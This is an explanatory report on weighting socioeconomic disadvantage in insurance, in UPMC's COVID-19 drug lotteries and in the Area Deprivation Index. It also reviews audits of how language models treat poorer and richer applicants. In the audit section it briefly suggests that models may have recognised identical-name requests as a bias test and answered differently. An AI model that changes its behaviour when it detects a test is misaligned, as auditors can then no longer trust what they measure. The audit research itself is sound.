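A defender of Hellman's view can answer that £20 is a small burden to spread over many people, while £80 matters a lot to someone in Nash's position, and that insurance pools costs between people anyway. They could add that the duty concerns the insurer's own conduct, so an insurer that charges more because of an injustice is not excused just because the alternative is imprecise. This seems persuasive where the injustice is well documented and the extra cost to others is small. It is less persuasive where people live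 in an area for many different reasons, since almost any risk factor has some unfairness in its history and an insurer could not ignore them all.

Public money could avoid part of the conflict. DISB suggests direct subsidies or refundable tax credits to offset disadvantages such as street parking and poor roads. In the example, paying £80 to each of the 700 low-income drivers in A would cost £56,000 and take nothing from low-income drivers in B, unless their taxes helped fund it. The insurer could still charge by expected cost, and drivers would still have a reason to park off the street. The city could also repair the roads, which would reduce claims.

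## Neighbourhood deprivation as a ground for priority in scarce medical treatment

When COVID-19 drugs were scarce, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), a large hospital system in Pennsylvania, held lotteries for them and used patients' addresses to give those from deprived neighbourhoods better odds. Like the special purpose credit programs described earlier, this made a socioeconomic attribute count in a person's favour, whereas car insurers charge people more for living in certain areas. But the lotteries also lowered the chances of other patients who were just as ill.

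### How the lotteries worked

UPMC held its first lottery in spring 2020 for remdesivir, an antiviral drug for patients hospitalised with COVID-19. It had 55 courses for 93 eligible patients. According to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*, some states sent remdesivir to hospitals that asked for it, which favours whoever asks first.

*A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (White, McCreary and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff calculated a baseline chance of receiving the drug from its supply and the expected number of patients, then adjusted that chance for each patient.

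| Patient | Change | Chance if the baseline is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in a deprived neighbourhood | +25% | 62.5% |
| Frontline essential worker | +25% | 62.5% |
| Likely to die within a year from another condition | −50% | 25% |
| Already on a ventilator or similar life support | −50% | 25% |

"Deprived" meant the three most deprived tenths of neighbourhoods in the state. White and colleagues give the example of a nurse's aide who lives in such a neighbourhood. His chance of getting the drug is 50% × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 75%. A computer picks a number from 1 to 100, and he gets the drug if it is 75 or lower. The number is 11, so he gets it.

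These boosts can use up the drug too soon. The State of Pennsylvania's *Example of Weighted Lottery Policy for Fair Allocation of Medications* describes a hospital with 25 courses for 100 patients, which gives each patient a baseline chance of 25 percent. If 40 of the patients come from deprived areas, their chance is raised to 31.25 percent, and no other adjustment applies, the hospital should expect to need 60 × 0.25 + 40 × 0.3125 = 27.5 courses. The last patients to fall ill would miss out unless the hospital lowered the baseline to about 23 percent. UPMC deliberately set its baseline a little high so that no courses would go unused, and it had none left for the last three days of the shortage.

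The next lottery, in December 2021, was for Evusheld, an injection to prevent COVID-19 in people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. UPMC had 450 doses for more than 200,000 eligible patients. It limited the draw to the 10,834 with the weakest immune systems and gave each of them one entry. The 1,800 who lived in roughly the most deprived fifth of US neighbourhoods got a second entry, as did homeless patients.

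There were about 12,600 entries for 450 doses. A patient from a deprived area had about a 7.1 percent chance of being drawn and anyone else about 3.6 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for everyone in an ordinary lottery. Because UPMC drew a fixed number of winners, giving patients from deprived areas better odds could not use up the supply early.

### What the evaluations found

In the Evusheld lottery, 131 of the 450 winners (29.1 percent) came from deprived areas, as McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) report in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*. When they simulated an unweighted lottery 10,000 times, an average of 16.6 percent of winners came from these areas. The second entry therefore moved about 56 offers to deprived areas. Only 125 winners received the injection. Most of the rest refused it, did not answer the phone or were no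 longer eligible. About 28 percent of winners received it, both in deprived areas and elsewhere, so the second entry moved only about 15 injections to deprived areas.

Black patients received 41 offers, compared with about 32 in the simulations. Only 3 of the 41 had the injection, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. That is 0.4 percent of all the Black patients in the lottery and 1.2 percent of the white ones. Staff reached a smaller share of the Black winners by phone, a larger share were no longer eligible, and a slightly larger share refused. The drug was free but the injection sometimes was not, and patients who refused often mentioned money, so better odds do little for people who can't be reached or can't afford the appointment.

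The remdesivir lottery raised the average chance that patients from deprived areas would receive the drug from 48 to 57 percent. With 93 patients, the lottery was too small to show much about who actually received it. Black and white patients did so at similar rates, 61 and 59 percent.

Neither evaluation measured whether the weighting prevented infections or deaths. Losing the Evusheld draw meant only a wait of up to about two months, because more doses arrived about every two weeks and UPMC eventually offered one to everyone in the draw.

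### How an area deprivation index works

UPMC identified deprived neighbourhoods with the Area Deprivation Index, which the University of Wisconsin publishes. The epidemiologist Gopal Singh designed the original in 2003. It has four steps:

1. Collect 17 census figures for each small area, including poverty, schooling, unemployment, car ownership and home values. The Wisconsin index uses census block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 residents.
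2. Standardise each figure by subtracting the national average and dividing by the standard deviation, so that dollars and percentages are on the same scale.
3. Multiply each result by a fixed weight and add them up.
4. Rank the areas from least to most deprived.

In symbols, with x for an area's figures and w for the weights,

score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − averageᵢ) ÷ standard deviationᵢ

The Wisconsin researchers left out step 2. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, recalculated the index without that step and matched their rankings almost exactly.

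In an area where 41 percent of people have incomes below one and a half times the poverty line and the median home is worth $96,800, poverty contributes 0.1037 × 0.41, or about 0.04, to the unstandardised score. Home value contributes −0.0688 × 96,800, or about −6,660, so poverty has practically no effect. Petterson found that home values and incomes account for about 99 percent of the score, leaving almost nothing for the other 15 measures. In the standardised version, poverty contributes 0.10 and home value 0.05.

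### Poor districts in expensive cities

Under the Wisconsin method, a poor district can look well off because its houses are expensive. The census figure for home values covers only owner-occupied homes, so a few costly houses can make a neighbourhood where nearly everyone rents seem less deprived than it is.

In Washington, D.C., none of the 532 block groups ranked among the most deprived 15 percent in the country, while Petterson's standardised version of the index put 85 of them in that group. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has used this 15 percent cutoff in its payments. With the standardised version, the share of block groups in the most deprived 15 percent rose from 1.5 to 16 percent in California and fell from 28.7 to 18.3 percent in Ohio, where homes are cheaper. A New York hospital that copied the Evusheld lottery would probably have given very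 few of the city's poor patients a second entry. Ranking areas within the state wouldn't have solved this, since homes in the city also cost more than homes upstate.

The index's makers defended it in a July 2023 article, which their centre summarises in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool*. They pointed to the many studies that link the index to health. Petterson replied that almost any measure of poverty correlates with health. In a passage Petterson quotes, the makers also dismissed their critics' articles as "opinions without a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution". More than 2,500 papers now use the index, according to the centre's page *About the Neighborhood Atlas and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*.

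Later research partly supports the defenders. *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 2.8 million patients and found that both the Wisconsin index and a standardised version were among the best area measures for predicting high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease. But in small towns and rural areas, the Wisconsin index did not predict high blood pressure.

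Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, also offer an alternative, a corrected index with published code. It explained life expectancy better than Wisconsin's index where the two rankings differed by 20 points or more, and about equally well elsewhere. The improvement was modest, and they were testing their own index. Still, the rankings differed by at least 40 points in areas with about 13 million residents. Wide use of the Wisconsin index in research does not justify its errors to people who live in the places it ranks badly.

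### Individuals who differ from their neighbours

Even a perfect index describes an area rather than each person in it. Suppose two patients have had the same transplant. One is a retired dentist who owns a restored house in a poor part of Pittsburgh, and the other is a home-care aide who rents a basement room in a rich suburb. Because of where they live, the dentist gets two entries and the aide gets one.

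Neighbourhood deprivation often doesn't match a patient's own hardship. Cottrell, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data*, studied 36,578 patients at community health centres, using a different deprivation index. Forty percent of those who reported trouble with food, housing or money lived outside the most deprived quarter of areas, and 57 percent of those who reported none lived inside it. Classifying patients by address was correct for only 48 percent, while assuming that nobody had any trouble would have been correct for 70 percent. The centres mainly serve poor people, so address would probably be more accurate among patients in general.

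The dentist's second entry was a mistake if UPMC wanted to help poor people. If UPMC wanted to slow infection in crowded districts, the entry may have been justified, because the dentist may face some of the same exposure as his neighbours, whatever his income. Limburg and colleagues found that area measures generally predicted the three illnesses better than a person's own education or household poverty did, but that these individual measures predicted death better.

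Area measures are also quick to use. A hospital already has the patient's address and can look up the score in seconds, whereas UPMC would have had to ask nearly 11,000 people about their income within a few weeks. Limburg and colleagues add that area measures may be less open to error and fraud. They are less intrusive too, because patients don't have to prove their income to get a drug.

UPMC could instead have given Medicaid patients a second entry in the Evusheld draw. It already knew the insurance status of 88 percent of the patients in the draw, and 1,082 of them were on Medicaid, for which people generally qualify by having a low income. Medicaid status is evidence about the individual patient, and UPMC could have used it without asking anyone for more information. But it would have missed many poor patients with other insurance or none, so a hospital might reasonably use both Medicaid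 status and neighbourhood deprivation.

The main legal risk is a claim of racial discrimination. Pennsylvania's guidelines did not let hospitals consider race directly, and US civil rights law does not generally protect income or address in health care. But White and colleagues describe priority for deprived areas as an "indirect" way to narrow racial gaps. A challenger could borrow the reasoning of the new credit rule, which does not apply to hospitals, and call this intentional proxy discrimination. Using household income instead would not remove the risk if the hospital chose it for the same reason.

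### Arguments for and against priority

McCreary and colleagues' main argument is that people in deprived areas are more exposed to the virus. They more often live in crowded homes, depend on public transport and can't work from home, so they are more likely to catch it and pass it on. A preventive drug may therefore do more good there. Suppose 4 in 100 patients from deprived areas would become seriously ill without the drug, compared with 2 in 100 elsewhere, and the drug prevents half of these cases. Then 100 doses would prevent two cases if given in deprived areas and one if given elsewhere.

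This argument does not work for remdesivir, because everyone in that lottery already had COVID-19. Priority there has to rest on unequal access to care and on the higher death rates among poor and minority groups. UPMC had partly addressed the access problem by searching its records for eligible patients instead of waiting for doctors to refer them. It also spread the remdesivir across 21 hospitals after the government had sent it all to one.

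One objection is that equally sick patients have equal claims. Two people with the same transplant, on the same medicines, had very different chances of getting Evusheld because of where they lived. Supporters can answer that the two had different risks of infection, but they know this only for areas, not for individual patients. The hospital was judging people by their neighbours, as a car insurer does. Patients outside deprived areas at least lost little, about 0.6 percentage points of their chance. Favouring patients from deprived areas is easier to defend than the size of the boost, which raised their chances by a quarter in one lottery and doubled them in the other.

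The address rule is a poor tool for favouring Black patients without mentioning race, which weakens any charge by critics that it is a hidden racial preference. Of the 1,800 patients who got a second entry, 1,421 were white, and 425 of the 767 Black patients did not get one. A hospital whose main aim is to narrow racial gaps therefore shouldn't expect much from the rule.

### Fairness and welfare as different standards

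Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, contrasts two ways to judge a decision rule. A **fairness standard** starts from a legitimate aim, such as an employer's profits, and accepts unequal treatment that serves it. A **welfare standard** considers how well off the decision leaves people, usually giving more weight to those who are worse off. Kasy imagines a university that admits minority students with lower predicted grades. An auditor calls this biased because applicants with the same predicted grades get different results. The policy may still be acceptable under the welfare standard because the places help people who start with less.

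Under the fairness standard, whether the second entry for Evusheld is fair depends on the hospital's aim. If the aim is to protect the patients with the weakest immune systems, all 10,834 have the same claim and the second entry is unfair. If the aim is to prevent as much illness as possible, a higher risk of infection can justify the second entry.

The welfare standard can favour the poorer patient even when both would benefit equally. In Kasy's version, each person has a level of welfare Y, and society tries to maximise the average of v(Y), where v is a curve that rises more slowly as Y increases. Suppose v is the square root of Y, and a dose raises the poorer patient's welfare from 36 to 49 and the better-off patient's from 81 to 94. Each gains 13 points, but v rises by 1 for the poorer patient (from 6 to 7) and by only 0.7 for the other (from 9 to 9.7). The better-off patient would have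 to gain 19 points, from 81 to 100, to have an equally strong claim.

If all patients have equal claims, they should have equal chances, but if doses do more for welfare in deprived areas, all 450 should go to the 1,800 patients there. Neither standard leads naturally to double odds. UPMC's lottery was a compromise between the two, and Pennsylvania's guidelines also called for every eligible patient to have a chance.

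Kasy mainly objects that fairness standards protect the decision-maker's interests, especially profits. This objection is stronger against a lender than against a hospital trying to prevent illness. Inequality within neighbourhoods also matters under the welfare standard, so the hospital has a reason to find out that the dentist is rich and the aide is poor.

### Deprivation in US health payments

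Deprivation indices are better suited to paying hospitals and doctors than to choosing patients. A clinic with 5,000 patients will have some rich patients from poor areas and some poor patients from rich areas. The index misclassifies both groups, but these errors partly cancel out in the clinic's total payment. The house-price error remains, because it affects whole cities in the same direction.

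The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and the state of Maryland have directed extra money to providers with patients in deprived areas, according to the Census Bureau (2026). Limburg and colleagues count seven states that combine area and individual measures to adjust payments. Much of the federal use of area measures involves accountable care organisations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals jointly responsible for the cost and quality of their patients' care. In 2023, Petterson notes, Medicare's Shared Savings Program began to give new groups larger advance payments if more of their patients had low incomes or lived in areas that the Wisconsin index ranked among the most deprived 15 percent.

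ACO REACH, a separate Medicare trial for such groups, replaced the Wisconsin index with a new area measure for 2025, according to AJMC's *CMMI's Latest Payment Models Address Health Disparities, but Challenges Remain*. Gladish and colleagues object that CMS has not disclosed how its revised index works, so outsiders can't check it for a similar mistake.

CMS has since cut back several payments tied to health equity. In October 2025, CMS (2025) announced that it would remove the health equity adjustment from the quality scores of groups in the Shared Savings Program. It kept a related adjustment to their spending targets but renamed it the "population adjustment", according to HPA's (2025) summary of the rule. For 2027 it also dropped a reward, formerly called the Health Equity Index, for private Medicare insurers that achieve good results for a certain group of members, according to a note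 by the law firm Hooper Lundy, *CMS Cuts Excellent Health Outcomes for All Reward Program* (2026).

ACO REACH ends on 31 December 2026, and LEAD, a ten-year programme, will replace it the next day, according to Jones Day's *Take the LEAD*. CMS will adjust LEAD's spending targets for how sick patients are, which it will judge for most patients by their diagnoses from the previous year. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, so they can look healthier than they are. Kasy describes a similar fault in an algorithm that relied on past health costs and gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

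## Experiments on how language models treat poor and rich applicants

Unlike the hospital lotteries, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no written weight for deprivation that anyone could check to see how much an address counts. A college or charity that uses a language model to judge applications can find out how it treats poor and rich applicants only by giving it many applications and comparing the answers.

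### An audit of college admissions

*'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 30,000 invented applicants to American colleges, with profiles based on statistics from the Common App, an application form that many US colleges share. Applicants from richer families tended to have higher scores on the SAT admissions test (a correlation of about 0.4 with household income), slightly better grades and more activities. The profiles gave four clues to the family's income without stating it: the ZIP code, whether the high school was public or private, whether the applicant qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they would be the first in their family to go to college.

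The researchers tested Qwen 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, small models from 2024 that anyone can download. They told each model to act as an admissions committee member at one of 60 colleges, all of which accept fewer than half of their applicants. In 4.8 million prompts, the model could answer only "admit" or "reject". In about 240,000 more, it also had to justify its decision in up to five sentences. Llama rejected almost everyone when it did not have to explain, so those decisions are weak evidence of its preferences.

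The other three favoured applicants who were the first in their family to go to college or had a fee waiver over others with similar academic records. The table gives odds ratios, like those for the French score. The figure before each arrow is for quick decisions, and the figure after it is for explained ones. "One academic group" means one step up when applicants are divided into five equal groups by academic record.

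| | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the family to go to college | 1.9 → 1.4 | 5.8 → 3.5 | 10.3 → 7.2 |
| Fee waiver | 2.3 → 3.7 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 1.9 → 2.1 |
| Both (the two ratios multiplied) | 4.3 → 5.1 | 11.7 → 6.0 | 19.2 → 15.2 |
| One academic group higher | 2.7 → 2.7 | 2.9 → 1.6 | 2.5 → 2.1 |
| Academic groups that both markers make up for | 1.4 → 1.6 | 2.3 → 3.9 | 3.3 → 3.7 |

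If an applicant with neither marker has a 10 percent chance of a quick "admit", an otherwise identical applicant with both markers has a 32 percent chance with Gemma, 57 percent with Mistral and 68 percent with Qwen.

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that explanation amplifies the preference, yet four of the six odds ratios for the individual markers fell. These findings can both be true because odds ratios shrink when decisions become more erratic, and the weight on academic record also shrank in Mistral and Qwen. A college would mainly care how weak an academic record the markers can make up for, and by that measure the preference grew in all three models, though only slightly in Gemma.

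### Is the preference a bias?

One defence is that a given test score is more impressive from a student who had no tutor and worked after school. The profiles give a rough estimate of how large an allowance this would justify. Suppose applicants with both markers come from families 1.5 standard deviations poorer than applicants with neither. If family income and SAT scores have a correlation of 0.4, these applicants' scores would be about 0.6 standard deviations lower on average. That is roughly the distance between neighbouring academic groups in the middle of the ranking, so an allowance of about one group would cancel the gap. Gemma gave somewhat more than that, while Mistral and Qwen gave two to four times as much.

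A college might still want the larger allowance if it cares about social mobility as well as future grades. That would be a welfare standard in Kasy's sense.

Other results are harder to defend. Applicants' odds of admission rose slightly with the income of their ZIP code, by 3 to 8 percent for each fifth of the income ranking, although a model that consistently allowed for hardship would have favoured applicants from poorer ZIP codes. The preference for applicants with fee waivers also depended on details of the prompt. When the prompt included the college's exact acceptance rate, the odds ratio for a fee waiver rose from 2.3 to 4.2 in Gemma and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 in Qwen.

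The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to label 60,000 of the explanations. When the applicant was first in her family to go to college, 84 percent of the explanations listed this as a point in her favour. When she was not, 46 percent listed that as a point against her. This penalty is another problem, because the models judged each applicant alone and having parents with degrees is not a defect in an application. The difference between a bonus and a penalty would hardly matter if applicants were competing for a fixed number of places, since a bonus for one would then be a loss for another.

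The prompts did not specify how much hardship should count, so these results don't prove that the models made mistakes. But a college that switched from Gemma to Qwen would more than double the weight it gives to hardship without anyone deciding to.

### How the format changes the result

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, investigated why some audits find that models favour minorities and others find the opposite, sometimes for the same model. He wrote requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, and varied the claimant's name to signal race and gender. Fourteen models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then did three tasks:

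- **Rating:** score one request from 1 to 5.
- **Ranking:** put several requests in order of priority.
- **Allocation:** divide $10,000 among several requests.

When the models rated requests one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, although that could be chance, and Black claimants showed no difference. The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants, and it is small. The switch from rating to ranking always coincided with the switch from single requests to side-by-side ones, so the experiment can't show which caused the reversal.

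The racial gap was also larger when the test was disguised. When requests were identical except for the name, most models split the money equally, and the average gap was $36. The gap was $121 when the requests also differed in other ways, with names and stories balanced across the whole experiment. The models may have recognised the first version as a test of bias. Lukk accepts that they may also have been right to split the money equally between people with identical needs.

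Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they reran Lukk's original aid requests on the new models, the differences were in the same direction as before but could have been due to chance. Unlike Lukk, they explicitly allowed the models to rank applicants equally, which may explain part of the disagreement.

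Their checks would be useful in any audit of how models treat income. They planted a known gap in some of the rankings to test their method. It measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. They also made up groups that did not differ in race, to measure how often the method finds a gap that isn't there. Finally, they tested the effect of list order and found that being listed first improved a ranking by 0.11 places, about as much as the largest difference between groups.

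In one side experiment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white applicants, but by accident they had received weaker applications. The difference disappeared once the researchers compared the same applications. It would be even easier to mistake a difference in applications for an effect of income, because poor and rich applicants usually differ in many other ways. An auditor who uses real files will have this problem from the start.

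A single audit therefore measures a model in one format. A charity that plans to rank requests in batches should test the model on realistic batches, because it can infer little about the rankings from a good result on single ratings.

All of Lukk's claimants needed money. He varied the cause of their need but not their social class, and the cause affected the allocations far more than race did. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had made a poor choice, such as quitting a job. The second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as drinking. These differences break a charity's rule if the rule is to help whoever has the least. A charity that wants to consider conduct may find them acceptable, but it should make that decision itself.

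### Forced choices between social classes

In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two people described only by a class label, such as "upper class" or "working class". In one question, the models had to choose which of the two should get a client-facing job based on first impressions of their clothing. Each model answered 240 questions, built from 40 templates and six pairs of classes, and two researchers judged whether each answer was biased.

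Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the fewest biased answers, 1 in 240 (0.42 percent), and Mistral's small model gave the most, 81 in 240 (33.75 percent). For the two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the rate was between 5 and 7 percent. Most of the models date from 2025. Across all models, 25 percent of answers about lifestyle were biased, compared with 2 percent of answers about education and 0.3 percent of those about crime.

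Kumar and colleagues report the highest rate of bias, 19 percent, for upper class against upper-middle class, and a rate of 11 percent for upper class against working class. These figures contradict their suggestion that bias is strongest between distant classes.

The questions in *SocioEval* contain no fact that could justify choosing either person, so a choice based on class is a fair sign of prejudice. But the paper counts a refusal as unbiased, and Anthropic's two Claude models refused more than 80 percent of the time. A lender can't use a model that refuses to decide, and the paper doesn't show what these models would do with a full application.

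### Answers about eligibility for benefits

How a person writes can also reveal something about her background. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and added a question to the end of each. One set of 100 questions covered 50 US government benefits. Each question included all the facts that determine eligibility, and the correct answer to half of them was "eligible".

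One study tested Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Qwen 3 with 32 billion. Both models were less likely to answer that a person was eligible if the person was a woman or non-binary than if the person was a man, although the questions were the same. The study compared people by gender, ethnicity, age and similar traits, but not by income. It also measured whether the answers were consistent but not whether they were correct, so it does not show how many women would wrongly give up on a claim.

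Kearney and colleagues mostly report how many questions had a statistically significant difference between groups, but with thousands of conversations, even a tiny difference can be significant. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the differences. They used half of the benefit questions and three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). Where groups differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged 2.2 percentage points and never exceeded 4.9.

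A gap of 2.2 points is small for one person, but if 100,000 people from each of two groups asked a question, 2,200 more people in one group would hear that they do not qualify. The differences between individual conversations were much larger, up to 50 points in some subject areas. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the person's identity did. This influence is a fault even if it affects every group equally, because an earlier chat about travel has no bearing on who qualifies for a benefit.

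### One loan and one grant

In many audits, the auditor writes a prompt, changes only the words that indicate a person's group, and counts any change in the answer as bias. This test is a practical version of counterfactual fairness, and it works well for race in most decisions. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups.

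The test goes wrong when the marker is income and income is relevant. Suppose a lender approves loans only if the instalments are at most 20 percent of the applicant's reliable income. An auditor writes this prompt:

> The applicant earns $1,500 a month and wants a loan with instalments of $400 a month. The lender's limit is 20 percent of income. Should it approve the loan?

When the applicant's income is $1,500, the loan instalments take 27 percent of it, so the model should refuse the loan. If the auditor changes her income to $4,500, the share falls to 9 percent and the model should approve. A model that gives these answers does what the lender asked, but the simple test counts the difference as bias against the poor. A model that approved both loans would pass the test, but it would leave the poorer borrower with a debt she could not afford.

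With a grant, the same mistake runs the other way:

> A charity gives $500 for school equipment to families with an income below $2,000 a month. This family has $1,700 a month. Should it receive the grant?

The correct answer is yes, but it becomes no if the auditor raises the income to $5,200. The simple test counts this change as a bias against the rich. A model could pass the test by giving the grant to everyone, which would soon use up the charity's money, or to no one.

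The simple test is still right when income should play no part. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) reports that four models gave more complex explanations of maths and science problems to students from high-income families than to those from low-income families. With GPT-4o-mini, one gap for Indian students was 0.43 of a school grade. More complex explanations are not always better, but family income is a poor guide to what a student can understand.

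### Fixing the rule first

A better test starts with the decision the institution wants:

1. Write down the rule, including which facts count and how much.
2. Write pairs of applications in which the rule requires a different answer, and other pairs in which it requires the same answer.
3. Work out the correct answers before running the model.
4. Count the model's departures from the rule, separating those that favour the poorer applicant from those that favour the richer one.

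With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the direction of a departure is

excess = (model's answer for richer − model's answer for poorer) − (rule's answer for richer − rule's answer for poorer)

A positive excess means the model favours the richer applicant more than the rule does, and a negative excess means it favours the poorer one more. If a model approves both loans in the example, the excess is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. If it approves both grants, the excess is (1 − 1) − (0 − 1) = +1. Ignoring income therefore favours the poorer applicant for the loan and the richer one for the grant, relative to the rule. The auditor also needs to check each answer separately, because a model that wrongly approves two people whom the rule would refuse still has an excess of zero.

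Suppose the lender tests three models on 200 pairs of loan applications. In 100 pairs, the amount of income differs enough that the rule approves one applicant and refuses the other. In the other 100, only the source of income differs (a benefit instead of wages of the same size and duration), and the rule approves both applicants. Whenever a model treats the two applicants in one of the first 100 pairs differently, it favors the one the rule approves.

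| Model | Answer changes with amount | Answer changes with source | "Biased" pairs in the simple test | Pairs that depart from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows the rule closely | 97 | 2 | 99 | 5 |
| Marks down benefits | 97 | 30 | 127 | 33 |

The model that approves everyone does best on the simple test, while the model that follows the rule does best on the test against the rule. The test against the rule also identifies the third model, whose treatment of benefits would break US credit law. Errors in each direction need to be counted separately because they can cancel out. If 15 of the third model's 30 errors on income source hurt benefit recipients and 15 hurt wage earners, the average would be zero, but 30 people would still have received the wrong answer.

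*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes a mortgage audit that first checks whether a model's approvals rise with credit scores, then tests the effect of applicants' names while controlling for income and loan size. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) keeps income and the requested loan fixed while changing clues to social position, such as the applicant's university, city or employer. Wang and colleagues pair questions where groups should be treated differently with questions where they should not, and score a model on both.

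Tests that hold finances fixed can find problems that a comparison of rich and poor applicants would miss. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 who wants to borrow $3,064. The model rejected her application when it was full of grammatical errors and approved it when the English was flawless. It justified the rejection by citing her credit score, which was the same in both versions. Grammar is irrelevant under a rule about ability to repay, so the model departed from that rule in a way that is likely to affect people with less schooling or a different first language.

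This method is limited because many institutions have no precise rule, as with the colleges that weigh an applicant's whole background. An auditor can then report how strongly a model favours poor applicants, as Nghiem and colleagues did, but should not call the result an error until the college has decided what preference, if any, it wants to give them. Benefit eligibility is easier to test because the rules of the scheme determine who qualifies. Kearney and colleagues already had the correct answer to each of their questions, so they could have counted wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals.

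A rule can also be unfair. A model that perfectly applied an income requirement of three times the full rent would pass the test and still exclude nearly every voucher holder. The auditor should therefore examine the rule, using the legal and moral arguments that would apply if a person made the decision.

### Newer models and inferred wealth

Newer audits often leave out class. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) covers 506 everyday decisions by GPT-5.4, with a partial rerun on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. It varies race, gender and political views but not income.

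Another November audit, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), does include poverty. In one of its stories, a person who supports a family of four on $6,000 a year tries to steal medicine for an elderly mother. The model estimates the probability that the person did the right thing, and the audit treats a low estimate as harshness toward the poor. But a low estimate may only reflect disapproval of theft. To separate the two, the auditor would need to compare the estimate with the model's estimate for a rich thief, and decide beforehand how far need should excuse theft.

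The newest models in these experiments on wealth are Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested them as personal assistants, along with 10 other models. None of the studies covers the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026.

Priyanshu and colleagues had the assistants recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to 32 invented users, all called Alex. The users made the same requests and had the same options, but their profiles and emails suggested different levels of wealth. Over 325,000 runs, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. In *SocioEval*, Anthropic's models had the lowest rates of bias, mainly because they refused to choose. The versions and tasks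 differ, but a company's models can evidently refuse to compare social classes and still take wealth into account when making recommendations.

A price gap alone doesn't show that the assistants did anything wrong, because someone with more money may prefer a more comfortable seat. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) similarly notes that suggesting pricier restaurants and shops to people with higher incomes may be useful personalisation or a stereotype. Priyanshu and colleagues removed the ambiguity by also running a version in which the user asked for the cheapest option. The user's apparent wealth should then have made no difference, but it still affected what some of the assistants recommended.

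Hiding the financial information reduced the gaps for flights, which had ranged from $92 to $198, to at most $17. Hiding other clues was much less effective. When the researchers hid information about users' jobs but left their finances visible, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month.

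## An AI assistant asked to rank households for rent relief

Imagine a French town with money for ten grants of €1,500 to tenants who are behind on their rent. Forty households apply. The council's written rule limits the grants to households with incomes of at most €1,800 a month and gives priority to those at the greatest risk of eviction. A caseworker gives an AI assistant a spreadsheet of each household's income, benefit status, arrears and postcode, and asks it to rank them. The audits in the previous section show only how models tend to handle applications like these, so we can't infer from them what a model should do.

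### What each field is for

The rule uses income only as a cutoff. The assistant removes every household above €1,800, even one on €1,810, and in this example 32 remain. It can list the €1,810 household separately in case the council allows exceptions, but it shouldn't put it back in the ranking.

Below the ceiling, the rule is less clear. A household on €900 a month will find it harder to pay off its debt than one on €1,700, so income is some evidence of the risk of eviction. But the council may have meant the ceiling to be the only income test. Both readings are reasonable and produce different lists, so the assistant should ask which one the council intended.

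Arrears matter most for the second part of the rule, but the spreadsheet lacks the information needed to interpret them. A debt of €2,400 is four months' rent on a €600 flat but three months' rent on an €800 one. A tenant who owes two months' rent and has a court date is probably in more danger of eviction than one who owes four months' rent to a patient landlord. The assistant can help most by asking for two more columns, one for the rent and one for the stage of any eviction proceedings.

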